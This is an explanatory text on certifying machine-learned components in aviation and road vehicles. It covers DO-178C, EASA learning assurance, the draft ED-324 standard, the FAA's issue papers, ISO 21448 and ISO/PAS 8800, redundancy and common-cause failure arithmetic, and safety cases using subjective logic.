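Every method so far leaves part of a network's behaviour unknown, but engineers and regulators still have to decide whether a system containing it may fly or drive. Aviation authorities have long faced the same problem with ordinary software. Nobody can show by testing that a flight computer's software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, so the authorities assess how carefully the developer worked. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the FAA and EASA accept.

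Engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have, and this grade determines the software's level under DO-178C: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The standard sets no failure rate for software. Instead, it requires more checks at higher levels, some of them by people who did not write the code.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

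The checks rely heavily on tracing code to requirements and on finding code that no test has run. Neither is much use for a network, because its weights don't correspond to particular requirements and a single test usually runs all of its code.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE, assesses whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, summarises the concerns. The standards for software, hardware and whole systems all assume that people specify the behaviour, but a machine-learning component's behaviour comes from its training data. Gaps in that data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests are poor at finding. Engineers also have to fit a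 component with statistical performance figures into an otherwise deterministic system.

DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network, because a programmer can write a requirement to multiply certain inputs by certain weights and check that the code does so. This check ensures that the flight computer applies the weights correctly, but not that the resulting answer is right. A developer could follow the standard and still install a detector that misjudges the distance to every narrow runway.

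### Learning assurance

The missing checks cover everything that determines the weights. EASA calls them learning assurance and sets them out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. They are meant to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network generalises well enough to meet its requirements.

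Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements down the left side and tests up the right. Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process, which is two Vs in a row. The developer specifies the data, trains the network and tests it, then installs it on the aircraft's computer and tests it again.

For a runway detector, the developer starts by listing the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and their ranges, including some that affect only the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The ODD may be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. If it excludes snow, for example, the developer has to specify how the system will detect snow.

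The developer then writes requirements for the data's origin, label accuracy, and coverage of the ODD. For example, EASA suggests checking coverage by dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the images in each box. In safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this rule does not prevent leakage, because successive frames from the same landing are different data points and can be split between the sets.

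Before training, the developer chooses the performance measures and the acceptable level for each. EASA doesn't prescribe these levels because they depend on the use. The developer also has to show that training is repeatable, and that small changes in the data or the random starting weights don't substantially change the result. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained networks with equal test scores can behave differently under unusual conditions, so these checks address that problem only if the developer compares the networks under such conditions.

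EASA also asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. It concedes that these are often too loose for large networks, as the MLEAP project later confirmed, and suggests using a large test set instead. A developer who retrains the network after it does badly on the test set may need to collect a new one.

Finally, the developer tests how stable the network's output is under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and how robust the network is in adverse conditions, such as fog. The stability tests must cover the whole ODD, including edge cases. For a camera network, the developer can only test a selection of cases, since no proof covers every image in the ODD.

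The developer checks that the installed network still performs as it did after training. This matters because engineers often shrink a network to fit an onboard computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.

### Where the European rules stand

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would add this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) did not list the second proposal among its recent publications.

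On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and operations in which no person may be present (EASA, 2026).

The industry standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on example applications and reinforcement learning were due in June 2027.

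The first edition of the standard will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. A developer must first assess the hazards, and can't use the standard if the assessment gives level A or B. The method that Evans and Armellin used to train their rendezvous controller would qualify, but the reinforcement learning that Raz and colleagues used for their descent controller would not.

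### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not issued general requirements for learned functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency works within its existing rules and settles new questions project by project in documents called issue papers. It will limit its first approvals to networks that do not learn during operation.

In one early project, Collins Aerospace developed a network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Since the pilots decide whether to follow the advice, the function is level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. Cofer works for Collins, so this favourable account comes partly from the applicant.

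The project is a useful precedent for networks that imitate a known algorithm. An engineer can run the original algorithm, such as the ACAS Xu lookup table, on any input and compare its output with the network's. No such algorithm exists for a pedestrian detector, so the precedent doesn't solve the detector's hardest problem.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis on process in ED-324, and would rather evaluate the installed network itself. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

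- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- what the network does inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error in use, and the statistical confidence in the network's output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

These are close to the entries on a sensor's data sheet. The FAA's list directs the applicant's effort towards the component's behaviour, though it does not make these items easier to measure.

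### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of the two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents that matter most for networks in cars. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The Tempe crash is an example, because Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions as designed. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to make the known hazards safe and find the unknown ones. They must also define an acceptable level of risk for the vehicle function, such as fewer injuries than human drivers cause, and work out how much testing would support it.

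ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI components in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, control data quality from collection to use, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough.

None of these documents or authorities prescribes a general failure rate for a network.

| Source of the rules | Main evidence | Who sets the numbers for the network |
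|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Traced requirements, reviews and tests | Nobody, since software has no failure rate |
| EASA's concept paper | Records of data and training, plus measured performance | The applicant |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Process evidence, scaled to the effect of a failure | The developer, from system requirements |
| FAA | Measured properties of the installed network | The applicant, for each project |
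| ISO 21448 | Analysis and testing of scenarios | The developer, for the vehicle function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Records of data and development, and a safety argument | The developer, from vehicle requirements |

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for which the authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability of the network itself. Aviation's limits on failure probability per flight hour apply instead to the aircraft's systems, so the designer has some freedom in how to divide a limit between the network and the parts that back it up.

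### How a system can meet a target that its network cannot

If a network misses an obstacle in one encounter out of 1,000, and a monitor misses 1% of those obstacles, the system fails with probability 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per encounter, a hundred times less often than the network alone. Tests can demonstrate the network's miss rate of 10⁻³ fairly easily.

The calculation goes wrong if the 1% comes from a test of the monitor on ordinary obstacles. The obstacles that the network misses are probably harder than average, and may be hard for the monitor too. Suppose fog causes 10% of the network's misses and also blinds the monitor, which uses the same camera. The monitor still catches 99% of the other misses. The system's failure probability is now

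10⁻³ × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 10⁻³ × 0.109 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is eleven times the original figure. Even a monitor that caught every miss outside fog would only reduce it to 10⁻⁴. To reach 2 × 10⁻⁵, the engineer would have to cut the share of misses with a common cause from 10% to about 1%.

The independence assumption is therefore the weakest part of most redundancy calculations, and verifying it takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of the network's misses, an engineer needs to observe 299 of the network's misses and find that the monitor caught them all. At one network miss per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as it would take to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per encounter by testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli made the same point about separately written programs. An engineer could collect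 misses faster with a directed search, but fog might then cause a larger or smaller share of them than it does in operation.

Designers can reduce common causes of failure by giving the monitor a different sensor, such as radar, and training any network it contains on separate data. They should also look for causes that a different sensor doesn't remove, such as a shared power supply failing or a parked lorry hiding a pedestrian from both camera and radar.

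A developer who adds a monitor must still work carefully on the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not reduce the assurance required of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system, and the FAA did not reduce it for Collins either.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one has evidence behind it. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the smaller claims might be:

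- The detector finds pedestrians often enough in each kind of weather (evidence from tests).
- Each kind of weather makes up a stated share of driving (evidence from driving logs).
- The car slows down when conditions leave the ODD (evidence from tests of the monitor).
- The brakes stop the car in time after a detection (evidence from the test track).

Each piece of evidence covers a gap that another leaves, though none characterises the detector on its own. The argument also makes assumptions visible, so a reviewer can ask, for instance, whether the same fog would cause both the detector and the monitor to fail.

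*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) proposes a way to do the statistical part of this work for one component at a time. The method divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn. For each situation, the engineer records its assumed frequency and an estimate of how often the component succeeds in it. The overall success rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by the assumed frequencies.

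The estimates use a notation called subjective logic, which keeps track of how much evidence there is. With r successes and s failures in a situation,

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

expected success rate = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 50%. As the evidence grows, the uncertainty approaches zero and the expected rate approaches the measured rate.

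Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector and a public collection of road images. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the images (65%). Many of those it missed may have been small and distant. The table shows three of the situations, with shares of encounters invented for this example.

| Situation | People found | Expected success rate | Uncertainty | Assumed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
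| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 | 80% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58.1% | 0.005 | 15% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25.0% | 0.083 | 5% |

The weighted total is 0.80 × 65.0% + 0.15 × 58.1% + 0.05 × 25.0% = 62%. This is close to the overall rate of 65%, even though the detector misses three quarters of the people in fog. The estimates for each situation are more useful to an engineer than the total because they show where to restrict the ODD or collect more images.

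Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a case for more testing, because it has only 22 observations. But if those observations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 42%, well below the rate in clear daylight. That is enough reason to keep the detector out of fog. The main doubt is whether they are independent, since several of the people may appear in the same image.

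The method also depends on sorting the evidence correctly. Mislabelling 1% of the clear daytime evidence as fog, for example, would add about 42 observations to the 22 real ones and raise the expected success rate in fog from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues tested such mistakes and concluded that they mostly blur the differences between situations without creating false confidence. By their formula, however, the uncertainty for fog in this example would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the engineer would become more confident in a worse estimate.

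The general method also assumes that conditions are independent, because it multiplies their separate frequencies to get the frequency of a combination. If 2% of driving takes place in fog and 10% at dawn or dusk, this gives 0.2% for both. But fog is common at dawn. If half of all foggy driving happens at dawn or dusk, the true share is 1%, five times as high. Engineers can avoid this error by counting the combinations in driving logs.

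Herd and colleagues leave joining several components to future work. A complete safety case would need that step, for example to turn the detector's success rate into an assumption about when the brakes receive a warning. Until someone has tested it, whoever writes the safety case has to connect the components by other means and check the connection for common causes of failure.

### Does a careful process limit what a network can do?

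The FAA's objection to ED-324 points to a general problem with process evidence, which is that a developer can document every image and training run and still not know how the network will respond to the next unusual input. Such records for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one classifier would differ only in the random seed, so an engineer could not have used them to predict which copy would do better on pixelated images.

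DO-178C doesn't bound the behaviour of software either, as defenders of process evidence can point out. But engineers have decades of service experience with software written to such standards, and much less with networks developed under learning assurance. A programmer who reviews code carefully can also remove a particular error, whereas careful data collection only makes errors less likely.

The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a failure could do. EASA calls this proportionality a cornerstone of its approach. The effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. If the Collins network recommends a poor altitude, the pilots can ignore it, and the likely result is some extra fuel use or work. Process evidence and a good test score seem sufficient in this case.

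Restricting networks to levels C and D also keeps direct testing roughly feasible. By the zero-failure limit, 300,000 simulated flight hours without a failure are enough to support the rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour required for a major failure condition, but a hazardous one, at level B, would take 30 million hours. Developers of low-risk functions can therefore often add a measured limit on the failure rate to their process evidence, as long as the simulation is realistic.

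This reply depends on the function staying low-risk. Pilots who have received good advice for months may stop checking it, and EASA warns that just placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Success in low-risk functions also can't by itself justify moving to critical ones. Even a million flight hours without a bad recommendation would support a failure rate no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only for recommending altitudes.
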